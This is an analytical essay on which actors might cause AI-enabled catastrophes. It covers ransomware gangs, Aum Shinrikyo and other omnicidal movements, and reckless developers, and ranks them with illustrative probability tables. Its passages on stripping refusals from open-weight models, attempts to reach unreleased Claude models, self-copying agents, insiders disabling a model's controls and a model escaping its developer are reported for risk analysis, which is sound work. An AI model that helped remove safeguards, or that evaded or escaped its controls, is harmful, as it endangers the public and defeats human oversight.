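Profit-seeking criminal groups have strong reasons not to want a catastrophe. A gang that extorts money needs working payment systems and victims who are alive, still in business and able to pay. Criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to an estimate in Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026), and that money would be worth very little if the financial system collapsed. A pandemic could also kill a gang's own members.

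A criminal group also wants the police to have more urgent things to do than pursue it. In May 2021 the ransomware group DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, and the company shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for several days. Drivers in the south-east emptied many petrol stations. DarkSide then said in a statement that it wanted to make money, not create problems for society, and promised to check the companies that its partners planned to attack. Within days it said it had lost its servers and was closing. The US government later recovered about half the value of the $4.4 million ransom.

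The statement suggests that DarkSide had not been checking its partners' targets carefully enough. DarkSide published it when American investigators were already looking for the group, so fear explains it at least as well as regret does. Even so, a malicious group responded to the prospect of punishment.

### Why profit doesn't make criminals careful

Criminals keep the ransom, while other people pay for the damage. Ransomware victims paid $820 million in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* (2026), although the total may pass $900 million as the blockchain analysis firm identifies more payments. @IT's *ランサムウェア「身代金総額は減った」が攻撃は増加* (2026) reports that one attack on Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 stopped production in several countries and caused an estimated £1.9 billion ($2.5 billion) of economic damage. That is about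 three times the known ransomware payments worldwide that year.

Limited liability gives a startup's owners a similar incentive, but a court can at least seize the startup's assets. The police have to catch a gang before a court can punish it, and if its members already face decades in prison, the threat of a longer sentence will hardly make them more careful.

Police attention increases with the damage, as DarkSide found, but it deters only harm that a gang can foresee. Many of the criminals in Anthropic's cases did not understand the networks they had broken into and let Claude handle the details. At an energy company, suspected ShinyHunters members claimed they could control the current in electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Someone with access to such equipment who doesn't understand it could do serious damage by accident.

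Falling income per victim may make this worse. The number of ransomware victims rose by 50% in 2025 while total payments fell by 8%, so attackers received about 39% less per victim. Chainalysis says 29% of victims paid, down from 63% the year before. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) gives 48%, but it counts only victims whose data the attackers encrypted.

AI makes it easier for gangs to make up for lower returns by attacking more organisations at a lower cost. The median payment was about $60,000, so if one attempt in a hundred ends in a payment that size, each attempt is worth about $600. A skilled human team would often cost more than that, while the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks cost between about $1 and $85 each in computing. But a gang that attacks thousands of organisations has little time to check whether one of them is a hospital.

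No outsider can audit a gang's precautions, and there are more gangs than there used to be. Chainalysis estimates that as many as 85 may now be active, after larger groups broke up. If each of the 85 had an independent 1% chance per year of accidentally causing a disaster, the chance of at least one such disaster in a given year would be about 57%.

Self-spreading code is an especially bad tool for anyone who wants to limit the damage. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that was supposed to spread quietly across the early internet. It checked whether a computer already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, in case an administrator had faked the answer. Copies piled up, and thousands of computers slowed or stopped. In 2017 WannaCry, a program that the American and British governments blame on North Korea, demanded ransoms as it spread. It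 disrupted hospitals across England and infected at least 200,000 computers, but earned its makers well under $1 million.

Most ransomware gangs have since preferred to choose their targets, which is more profitable and attracts less attention. An AI agent that copies itself could spread on its own and still choose targets as it went. Palisade Research's experiments suggest that this is becoming feasible against badly protected computers. The gang that released such an agent might be unable to stop it.

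### What criminal groups can afford

Dividing $820 million among 85 groups gives an average of $9.6 million each. The table compares that with the costs estimated earlier.

| Purchase | Cost | Share of an average group's ransom income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A final training run like GPT-5's | $92 million | 950% |
| A final training run like Kimi K2.5's | $8 million | 83% |
| An eight-chip server for a year | $140,000 | 1.5% |
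| 100 network attack runs with Claude Opus | $8,500 | 0.09% |
| 100 network attack runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro | $119 | 0.001% |

Most groups can spend less than the average. Many rent their software to partners who keep most of each ransom, and a core group that kept a fifth of the average would have about $1.9 million. A few groups earn much more. In 2024, one victim reportedly paid the Dark Angels group $75 million, enough for nine final training runs like Kimi K2.5's.

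Even a rich gang would have little reason to train a model. It would need experienced researchers and a large number of chips, and the result would be similar to a model it could have downloaded for free. North Korea has more money than any gang and might value a model that no foreign company could withdraw, but export controls make it harder for the country to get chips.

Criminal groups' realistic choices are open-weight models and commercial access, especially stolen access. When the suspected ShinyHunters members found a victim's AI keys, they used them to run further attacks at the victim's expense, and the activity appeared to come from the victim. Buying access to a victim's network is also cheap. According to figures cited by The Record, the average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, so one median ransom would pay for 135 more break-ins.

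Criminals have not yet gained the most capable models through stolen access. The attacks in Anthropic's September report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable and Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. If those safeguards hold, open-weight models will become more attractive to criminals as the models improve, even though they lag behind the frontier.

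Some criminals are already trying to get access to unreleased AI models. A Russian-speaking extortionist who had previously attacked hotel-booking companies tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. The extortionist attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Every attempt to reach the Claude model failed, but a more careless company might have let the attacker in.

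A gang that obtained a dangerous AI model could do the most damage by selling it. Criminals already sell passwords, network access and AI keys to whoever pays, and few ask what the buyer plans to do with them. A gang could therefore supply a buyer who wants to cause a catastrophe, even if the gang itself has strong reasons to avoid one.

Criminal groups are likely to cause more ordinary harm with AI than any other actor considered so far, but most of them would be worse off after a catastrophe and have access only to AI that others have already built. Evidence that a gang had sold access to an unreleased model, or released an agent it could not stop, would justify much more concern. If gangs with strong open-weight models consistently avoided attacking hospitals and power companies for several years, even where the police were weak, they would deserve more credit for restraint.

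## Apocalyptic and omnicidal movements

Omnicidal people and groups want all or nearly all humans to die. Very few people want this, but punishment is unlikely to deter those who do. They are clearly malicious, so judging them mostly means estimating how many there are and what they can get access to. A gang that sells a dangerous model may not ask what the buyer wants it for.

### Who wants everyone dead?

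Most terrorists don't want to destroy humanity. The terrorism researcher Zachary Kallenborn points out in George Mason University's *Schar School Scholar Warns of Existential Threats to Humanity by Terrorists* (2023) that they have constituencies and things they want to achieve.

Torres (2016) argues in *Agential Risks* that only someone both suicidal and omnicidal would cause human extinction on purpose. Al-Qaeda does not fit this description because it sends people to die so that its cause will survive. Religious groups have come closer. Some have wanted to destroy most of the world and others have killed themselves, but Torres found no notable group that combined the two.

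A later chapter by Torres, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes four goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war and causing extinction. The goal affects which weapon a group would choose. RISE, a small Chicago group of the 1970s, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with enlightened revolutionaries. Kallenborn and Ackerman note in *Existential Terrorism* (2023) that RISE would have had no use for a weapon that left the planet uninhabitable.

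Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three kinds of belief that could unite a group behind the destruction of humanity:

- Cathartic utopianism holds that a corrupt world must end so that a better one can replace it. Many believers expect a chosen few to survive.
- Extreme environmentalism treats humanity as a disease of the planet. In 1989 a notice in the *Earth First! Journal* called for research on a virus that would kill only humans.
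- Strong negative utilitarianism aims only to reduce suffering, and ending all human life would end all human suffering. They know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted it.

Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat* calls such motives "by no means common among terrorists".

Nihilistic violent networks don't fit neatly into any of these. The FBI uses the term "nihilistic violent extremism" for crimes motivated mainly by hatred of society and a wish to see it collapse. Members of one network, 764, blackmail children into harming themselves. Critch and Tsimerman imagine people who would kill everyone as the most powerful expression of their dominance, and a member of such a network might think that way. So far, though, these networks are known for abuse and small attacks.

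| Group | Aim | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aum Shinrikyo | A world war, after which its members would rule | It killed 20 people in two nerve-gas attacks |
| RISE | Killing humanity and starting again | Recruits told the police before any attack |
| Heaven's Gate | Leaving Earth before its "recycling" | 39 members killed themselves and nobody else |
| Islamic State | Victory in a final battle | It killed thousands and tried to build a state |
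| Voluntary Human Extinction Movement | Extinction through people choosing not to have children | It rejects violence |

### From belief to action

Apocalyptic belief alone is nearly useless as a warning sign. In a 2010 poll that Torres cites, 41% of Americans, or almost 100 million adults, said Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050, and hardly any of them have tried to hasten his return. Kallenborn and Ackerman distinguish believers who prepare for the end from those who think they must bring it about, and only the second kind is dangerous. Anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence, is also a poor warning sign by itself, since most anti-natalists simply don't have children.

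Individuals are harder to rule out than groups. Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people want to exterminate humanity. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom uses "apocalyptic residual" for actors who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He argues that if a technology is destructive and easy enough to use, even a tiny residual makes disaster extremely likely. He defines a disaster as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade.

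How easy a technology must be to use before it threatens civilisation depends on the damage one attack can do. Bostrom imagines a semi-skilled team of five that needs a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same team could instead make a disease that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

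Torres asks who would press a "doomsday button", and concludes that the two teenagers behind the Columbine school massacre probably would have. This seems plausible, but the thought experiment leaves out much of what has protected us. Someone could press a button in a moment of rage, while making a biological weapon takes months or years of tedious work, during which the rage may fade, the money may run out or a friend may call the police. AI increases the danger to the extent that it makes this work quicker and easier.

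### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best evidence of what happens when an apocalyptic group has plenty of money and trained scientists. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, started with a yoga school in the 1980s and built a religion from Buddhist, Hindu and Christian ideas. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia. Estimates of its wealth range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $1 billion.

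Asahara and his followers in Aum ran for the Japanese parliament in 1990 and lost badly. Aum then turned to weapons of mass destruction. According to *The Kameido Anthrax Incident*, Aum hoped to start an anthrax epidemic and then a world war, from which its members would emerge as a super-race. Aum therefore wanted mass death but not human extinction.

Danzig, Sageman and colleagues give the fullest account of the cult's weapons programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012). They interviewed key members, including some on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*).

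The biological programme, led by former virology graduate student Seiichi Endo, failed completely. The group first tried to make botulinum toxin, and one member reportedly fell into a tank of the product without becoming ill. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax from a building in the Kameido district of Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but the strain was harmless to people. A press report reposted by OODA Loop says the cult's scientists didn't know this, and that their sprayers kept clogging. Asahara also took some of the cult's doctors and nurses to Zaire, reportedly to look for the Ebola virus.

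The chemical programme went better. Masami Tsuchiya, a trained organic chemist, made the nerve agent sarin. In June 1994 members released it in Matsumoto, near the homes of judges hearing a case against the group, and killed seven people. On 20 March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo subway. Thirteen people died and thousands needed treatment.

Aum had planned something far larger than the subway attack. It built a plant to make thousands of kilograms of sarin a year, but accidents and breakdowns kept the plant from working as intended. In late 1994 Aum tried and failed to hire Russian chemical-weapons engineers to fix it. Aum expected a police raid, so it made the sarin for the subway attack in a hurry, and the quality was poor.

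In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig attributes the difference to the hands-on skill needed to grow bacteria, whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. Danzig and colleagues also found that the cult's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund the programmes but distorted how members developed and judged them. Few people wanted to tell Asahara that his weapons didn't work.

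### Would AI advice have helped Aum?

The judgements below assume a knowledgeable model without safeguards.

| What went wrong | Would good advice have prevented it? |
| --- | --- |
| The anthrax could not hurt people | It would probably have revealed the mistake, but Aum would still have needed a dangerous strain |
| Laboratory work was poor | Partly, since advice can't fully replace practice |
| The spraying equipment failed | Partly, since advice would still have to be turned into working equipment |
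| The chemical plant broke down | Partly, since a model could have done some of what Aum wanted from the Russian engineers |
| Leaders misjudged the results | Only if they had listened |
| The subway attack was rushed | No, because fear of the police caused the rush |

The most obvious benefit of AI to Aum would have been an early warning that its biological programme was failing. That might have made Aum more dangerous, because it could have moved money and staff to its chemical programme sooner. Many of its scientists were well educated but young and inexperienced, and an AI model could have given them the kind of advice a senior colleague would. A group like Aum may gain more from AI than a lone attacker, because it already has laboratories, staff and time and mainly lacks good judgement.

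Aum also kept trying after repeated failures, Bleek concludes in *CNS Issue Brief*. Danzig and colleagues compare the danger to Russian roulette, where most chambers are empty but some are loaded. If each of ten attempts had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 40%. If AI doubled the chance per attempt, that overall chance would rise to 65%.

A modern Aum would have little trouble getting a capable model, because, like a criminal gang, it could download one and remove the refusals.

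### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian, detonated a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. The explosion killed him and injured four other people, but the clinic's stored embryos survived. Investigators linked him to writings and recordings that expressed anti-natalist views and promortalism, the belief that people are better off dead.

American prosecutors later charged another man, Daniel Park, with supplying explosive ingredients to Bartkus. According to their complaint, records from an AI chat application show that Bartkus researched how to make powerful explosions three days before Park came to stay with him. The application's answers don't seem to be public. Park died in custody in June 2025, so no trial tested the allegations.

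AI may have made little difference. People built bombs of this kind long before chatbots existed, and Bartkus had a human accomplice who shared his interests. If the application answered him, it may only have saved him some searching, since he evidently found what he needed elsewhere if it refused. The case is stronger evidence about motive, because it shows that a person can believe human life should end, act violently on that belief and accept his own death, even though his attack could never have threatened more than one building and the people near it.

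His use of a chatbot was also unusual among documented cases. The Tech Against Terrorism study reported by CBS News found almost no such use by terrorists, though use at home is easy to miss.

### Does AI help novices with biology?

The best direct evidence in biology is a randomised uplift trial that Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. One group could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet.

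About four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with about five in the group without it (6.6%). A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the true effect could be anything from a large reduction to nearly a tripling.

The individual tasks provide more information because many more people completed them. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval ran from about 0.7 to 2.6, so the result is consistent with AI having no effect.

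If AI really does help by 1.4 times on each task, the advantage could grow over a long project. With five independent steps, the chance of completing them all would rise by a factor of

$$1.4^5 \approx 5.4$$

The trial's main result shows no such large gain. The steps are not independent, because a person with good laboratory technique tends to do well at all of them. Also, a task that most people already complete can't become 1.4 times as likely many times over.

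AI seems to help more with planning than with laboratory work. In a small trial that Anthropic reported in 2025, people using Claude Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about 2.5 times as high as plans by people with only the internet. Turning a good plan into a working weapon is still difficult, and Aum failed to do so in its biological weapons program.

There seems to be no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. This is a serious gap, since Claude Mythos Preview has probably crossed Anthropic's CB-1 threshold for helping people who have basic training, and Endo and Tsuchiya had much more than that. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence about what a trained group could do with a model from late 2026.

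Causing human extinction would be far harder than mass killing. Kallenborn and Ackerman think traditional microbiology is unlikely to produce a disease that could overcome both the natural limits on epidemics and the human response. A group that wanted to kill everyone would probably need a novel agent, which Anthropic's higher CB-2 threshold covers. Experts disagree about how soon modern biotechnology could provide one. Some cite persistent technical obstacles, while others regard such threats as close to certain.

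### An uncontrolled AI as the weapon

An omnicidal group could also try to kill people by releasing an AI that nobody controls. Kallenborn and Ackerman discuss this for artificial superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task. They expect safety standards to help little because terrorists would ignore them. The main obstacle would be access. Terrorists would need a sympathiser inside a leading company if building such a system takes an enormous data centre, but many more people could do it if a laptop and a cloud account are enough.

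There is no public evidence that any organised group has tried to use an AI agent to destroy humanity. The nearest example is from 2023, when an anonymous person gave that goal to an agent called ChaosGPT, but it looks more like a stunt than a serious attempt. The idea is less hypothetical now, because open-weight models have copied themselves between badly protected computers in experiments.

An uncontrolled AI would suit few of the motives described above. Aum wanted its members to rule afterwards, and nobody could promise that such an AI would spare them. An environmentalist would have to worry that it might strip the planet for materials, and someone who wanted to end suffering that it might create more. An uncontrolled AI would better suit a nihilist who doesn't care what happens afterwards. A successionist might welcome an AI that replaced humanity, but usually wouldn't want it to kill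 people.

Sabotage might be easier than building a dangerous AI. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe "existential spoilers", attacks that stop other people from preventing a catastrophe. An employee who secretly disabled the controls on a very capable model would need some technical knowledge but no laboratory or large budget. The attack would work only if the model was already able to cause a catastrophe without those controls. Governments could also create the danger by hastily removing an AI's safeguards to hunt terrorists.

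### Do malice and competence rarely coincide?

One common reason for optimism is that the people who most want mass death are seldom able to cause it. Suppose a fraction $w$ of $N$ people are willing to kill everyone and a fraction $c$ of people are able to make a suitable weapon. The expected number who are both willing and able is

$$N \times w \times c \times k$$

where $k$ is how common the ability is among willing people compared with everyone else. If willingness and ability are unrelated, $k$ is 1.

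Suppose that one in a million of the world's 8 billion people is willing and one in 10,000 is able. The expected number who are both is 0.8 if willing people are as likely as anyone else to be able ($k = 1$), and 0.08 if they are a tenth as likely ($k = 0.1$). The one-in-a-million and one-in-10,000 figures are invented, but a low $k$ is plausible because acquiring advanced laboratory skills takes years of patience and cooperation with colleagues, and people consumed by hatred of humanity may find both difficult.

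The historical record supports the claim only partly. Many violent extremists have been clever and well educated:

- Aum recruited scientists, doctors and engineers.
- Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had been a mathematics professor. He wanted to end industrial civilisation, but his bombs killed three people in 17 years.
- The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a biodefence scientist at an American army laboratory, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He had the right skills but apparently no wish to cause a catastrophe.
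- The sociologists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that, among violent Islamists from the Muslim world whose field of study they could establish, nearly half had studied engineering.

So general intelligence and malice occur together fairly often. Few people seem to want death on the largest scale and also have the money, the equipment and expertise in exactly the right field. AI could make such people less rare by supplying the expertise. If it raised the share of able people from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the expected number in the example would rise from 0.08 to 8, with $k$ still at 0.1. An AI tutor might also raise $k$, because an attacker would no longer need the temperament for a long scientific career.

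AI may also remove the need for accomplices. Kallenborn and Ackerman find it reassuring that a serious attack currently needs several people who share the same extreme motive, because any recruit might expose the plot. RISE's recruits told the police. The leader of the Maniac Murder Cult, a neo-Nazi network, allegedly asked an undercover FBI employee to give poisoned sweets to children in New York. If each of five recruits has a 20% chance of informing, the plot has a 67% chance of exposure. An open-weight model run at home could do part of the recruits' work without alerting anyone.

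A commercial model is riskier for an attacker to use because its developer can monitor conversations and alert the police. This protects the public only if the developer notices the threat in time. In the Palm Springs case, the chat records became public only after the bombing.

Attackers still need materials, equipment and laboratory practice, and AI removes these obstacles more slowly than it removes ignorance. This is a good reason to screen orders for synthetic DNA and control access to dangerous pathogens. Those measures work even against someone who has an excellent model and doesn't fear punishment.

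### How many such people are there?

Nobody has a good estimate of the apocalyptic residual. Bleek counts Aum's programme and the 2001 letters as the only two known attempts by non-state actors to make and spread biological weapons of this kind. If those were the only two attempts between 1990 and 2025, and the rate was constant, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 0.7 to 21 attempts per century. The count also depends on the definition used, since it excludes al-Qaeda, which sought biological weapons too. Neither of the two counted attempts aimed at extinction, and a rate for omnicidal attempts would be even more uncertain.

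The past rate may also be a poor guide to the future. Torres expects environmental damage to encourage both eco-terrorism and apocalyptic movements, because such movements tend to arise when people feel that their identity is under threat and see no ordinary solution. In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman judged the likelihood of terrorists causing existential harm to be "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term", but they warned that AI could lower the barriers considerably.

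The astronomer Milan Ćirković replies to Bostrom that society could shrink the apocalyptic residual by deradicalising people. This is worth trying, particularly with groups that recruit openly, but it can't reach a person who tells nobody what he believes. Partial success could also leave the risk high. If ten people were able to cause a catastrophe and each had a 10% chance of doing so in a given year, the yearly risk would be 65%, and halving their number would still leave it at 41%.

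Apocalyptic and omnicidal movements are the actors we would least want to have a dangerous model, but they are few and most have been incompetent. That incompetence would be much less reassuring if a trial of late-2026 models found that novices completed the laboratory sequence several times as often with AI as without it. If neither novices nor trained biologists gained much from such models in realistic tests, the main danger would remain the rare group that, like Aum, already has scientists and money.

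## Comparing the actors: a worked ranking

Extremists have the worst intentions, but a large developer gets a dangerous capability sooner and there are far more hobbyists than either. Comparing them means putting reach and care on one scale. A rough attempt needs three estimates for each kind of actor:

- $n$, the number of independent actors
- $p$, the chance per year that one of them causes a catastrophe once it has the capability
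- $d$, the delay in years before it gets the capability

"Catastrophe" has to mean the same thing for everyone, for example an event that kills at least a million people. If the actors fail independently, the formula used earlier for the unilateralist's curse gives the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe in a given year:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works.

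| Group | $n$ | $p$ | Chance of a catastrophe per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful laboratories | 3 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Less careful developers | 5 | 2% | 9.6% |
| Hobbyists | 10,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1.0% |

The developers rank first by a wide margin, even though hobbyists outnumber them two thousand to one. When the risks are small, the result is close to $n \times p$, so halving the number of actors helps about as much as making each one twice as careful.

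The delay matters when we look at a fixed period after the capability first appears. Over $T$ years, an actor that waits $d$ years is dangerous for only $T-d$ of them, so the formula becomes $1-(1-p)^{n(T-d)}$.

### What changes the order

The next table changes one input at a time. The laboratories have no delay, because they develop the capability.

| Case | Laboratories | Developers | Hobbyists |
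| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year, others wait twelve months | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| First year, others wait four months | 1.5% | 6.5% | 0.7% |
| A later year, after defenders have cut the others' risk by 90% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| A later year, all members of a group fail together | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.0001% |
| A later year, hobbyists are ten times as dangerous as assumed | 1.5% | 9.6% | 9.5% |

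Shortening the delay from twelve months to four reverses the first-year ranking but not the two-year ranking, which the developers lead either way. With a twelve-month delay, the developers' accumulated risk overtakes the laboratories' about two months after the developers get the capability.

A long delay does more good if defenders use it. Toner calls it an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. During this period, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She suggests helping operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment. Developers can also give vetted defenders early access to a model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) warns that denying such models to all defenders leaves organisations increasingly exposed to attackers who have similar ones.

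Defenders would have to remove 85% of the developers' risk to bring it below the laboratories'. That means removing about 15% of the remaining risk each month if they have twelve months to prepare, or 38% if they have four. Removing that much may be impossible in some fields. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, say biotechnology may favour attackers so strongly that even a better model can't protect people. Toner adds that a new technique could suddenly make existing public models much better at hacking, which would leave defenders no time to prepare.

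Correlated failures lower a group's risk. If all its members share a hidden flaw and fail together, the group is no more likely to cause a catastrophe than one member. When this is true of every group, the developers still rank first, but the hobbyists' risk becomes negligible. If only the laboratories share a flaw, perhaps because they use similar methods and hire one another's staff, their risk falls to 0.5% and the hobbyists overtake them. That lower figure is only partly reassuring, because defenders would have to deal with several laboratories failing at once.

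$p$ also changes with $n$. In Polborn's model, careful players relax their restrictions to match the most eager one. If the three laboratories did this and their $p$ rose to 2%, their combined risk would rise from 1.5% to 5.9%. However, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse depends on irrational actors, so adding actors may be less dangerous if each takes account of the others' reluctance.

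The last row of the table is the biggest problem for a firm ranking. Changing the figure for hobbyists from one in a million to one in 100,000 puts them level with the developers, and nobody has data that could distinguish between those two figures.

### An estimate from biology

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, makes a similar calculation for bioterrorism, with some evidence for his inputs. He estimates the chance that an individual or very small group makes a virus and starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. He then supposes that AI enables a further 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus about as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack.

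Multiplying out his central estimates gives the following chances that somebody in each group carries out an attack in a given year:

| Group | People | Without such AI | With such AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biologists with a doctorate and laboratory experience | 150,000 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| People with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering | 20 million | 0.16% | 3.4% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.05% | 1.0% |

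AI reverses the order of the first two groups. It doubles the share of biologists who could make the virus, from 20% to 40%, but raises the share of graduates from 1% to 11%. Righetti also assumes that twice as many graduates would try, because they would be more likely to succeed. He thinks that about one attack in five would start an epidemic. On these assumptions, AI raises the yearly risk of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05%.

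These figures don't account for new protective measures and are very uncertain. The 90% range for the risk with AI runs from 0.15% to about 13%. Six experts and five forecasters with strong records gave median estimates of 0.1% without such AI and 0.6% with it, although they had read Righetti's draft. Intent is the hardest part to estimate. Righetti used data on historical attacks, more common kinds of violence such as mass shootings, and surveys, and got estimates that differed by several orders of magnitude.

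*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) offers a general explanation for such reversals. In its model, an attacker has to complete a series of steps, and powerful actors are more likely to complete each one. Suppose 10 strong actors each have an 80% chance at every step, while 10,000 weak ones have a 20% chance. If an attack takes six steps, we would expect 2.6 strong actors and 0.6 weak ones to finish. If it takes four, we would expect 4 strong actors and 16 weak ones. Removing a few steps from a long, difficult attack can therefore make the likely culprit a weak actor instead of a powerful one.

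*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes most of the risk to the many people with few resources who would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. The disagreement is mainly about how many steps AI will remove. *Who Should We Fear More* also finds that the hardest step limits actors most. If AI makes planning easy but laboratory work stays hard, weak actors may gain much less than the number of easier steps suggests.

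### The seven kinds of actor

The table below compares the seven kinds of actor. The delay of 4 to 7 months is the measured lag of open-weight models in hacking, and other capabilities may spread faster or slower.

| Kind of actor | Motive | Main restraint | Main route | Delay | Usual fault | Confidence in the judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Startups short of money or computing power | Surviving until the next funding round | Some customers' demands, since they have little to lose in court | Training smaller models, distillation | 4–7 months | Careless, sometimes reckless | Medium |
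| Founders who reject safety constraints | Speed, growth and dislike of regulation | Customers and outside limits | Raising money for a strong team | 6 months or more | Careless, or reckless if they accept the risk | Low, because few of them control a dangerous model |
| Large firms whose leaders dismiss catastrophic risk | Beating their rivals | Governments, lawsuits and scarce staff | Training their own models | 0–6 months | Careless or reckless | Medium |
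| Hobbyists who remove safeguards | Curiosity and dislike of refusals | Almost none | Downloading | 4–7 months, plus a few days | Careless | Medium |
| People who release agents on purpose | Curiosity, money and publicity | Dependence on other companies' models and servers | Renting, then downloading | None if they rent, 4–7 months if they want an agent no developer can cut off | Careless | Medium |
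| Criminal groups | Money | Police, and the need for victims who can pay | Commercial or stolen accounts, open weights | None with safeguards, 4–7 months without | Malicious towards victims, careless about wider harm | Fairly high |
| Apocalyptic and omnicidal movements | Mass death, sometimes as a route to a new world | Lack of skill, materials and helpers | Uncensored open-weight models | 4–7 months, plus the practical work | Malicious | High about intent, very low about numbers |

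Most of these actors will not have dangerous AI until someone releases a capable open-weight model, and a single release could give it to hobbyists, criminals and extremists in the same week. The delay before each actor gets the capability therefore distinguishes leading developers from everyone else, but is little help in ranking the others.

Rough guesses for $n$ and $p$ give a yearly risk once every group has the capability. The last column shows how the result changes if $p$ is wrong by a factor of three for companies or ten for everyone else.

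| Kind of actor | $n$ | $p$ | Yearly risk | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Startups | 10 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 1.7–14% |
| Founders | 2 | 2% | 4.0% | 1.3–12% |
| Large firms | 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 0.7–6% |
| Apocalyptic and omnicidal movements | 20 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.2–18% |
| Hobbyists | 10,000 | 0.0001% | 1.0% | 0.1–10% |
| People who release agents | 1,000 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 0.1–10% |
| Criminal groups | 85 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.1–8% |

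It would be a mistake to read much into this order, since all the ranges overlap.

Companies rank first on the central estimates, mainly because each one has a much larger effect than a typical hobbyist. The guesses for apocalyptic movements have the widest range, which suggests that better evidence about them would help most. Learning whether there are two capable movements or two hundred would change the ranking more than another study of criminals.

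Neither table includes governments, so the rankings can't show how governments compare with the other actors. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson's complaint that AI companies focus on a lone terrorist with a virus and leave threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

### Are reckless organisations too incompetent to matter?

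Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, don't think the least careful organisations will necessarily be the least able to build dangerous AI. In *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, they say cutting corners often helps a company compete. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people after managers had played down a flaw they knew about. Both are still very large companies. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, and xAI won a contract from the US Department of Defense the same month.

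Volkswagen and Boeing are famous because they were large and successful. Firms that cut corners and soon collapsed are less likely to be chosen as examples, so these two cases can't show how competent reckless companies usually are. But the argument requires only that a few reckless organisations be competent, and xAI seems to be one. Epoch speculatively estimates that xAI used more than seven times as much computation to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used to train GPT-5.

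The claim about incompetence is partly true. The three companies with the best safety grades also have some of the strongest models, while Mistral, which came last, has much weaker ones. But incompetence may only delay the danger, because a mediocre developer can distil a better model, and anyone can download one. It can even add to the risk if it leads to weak security or a badly contained test.

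### Is the first developer the main danger?

The opposite view is that the first organisation to reach a capability is the main danger, however careful it is. Pilz and colleagues provide part of the case. Training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so more people could afford it. But the largest investors benefit from the same fall in cost and spend more, so they usually reach the next capability first and meet its dangers without anyone else's experience to learn from.

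This reasoning is most convincing for loss of control. If a model escapes its developer the week it finishes training, society has had no time to prepare, and Toner says her argument about adaptation doesn't cover that danger. This reasoning is weaker for misuse, because the first developer can keep the weights private and choose its customers.

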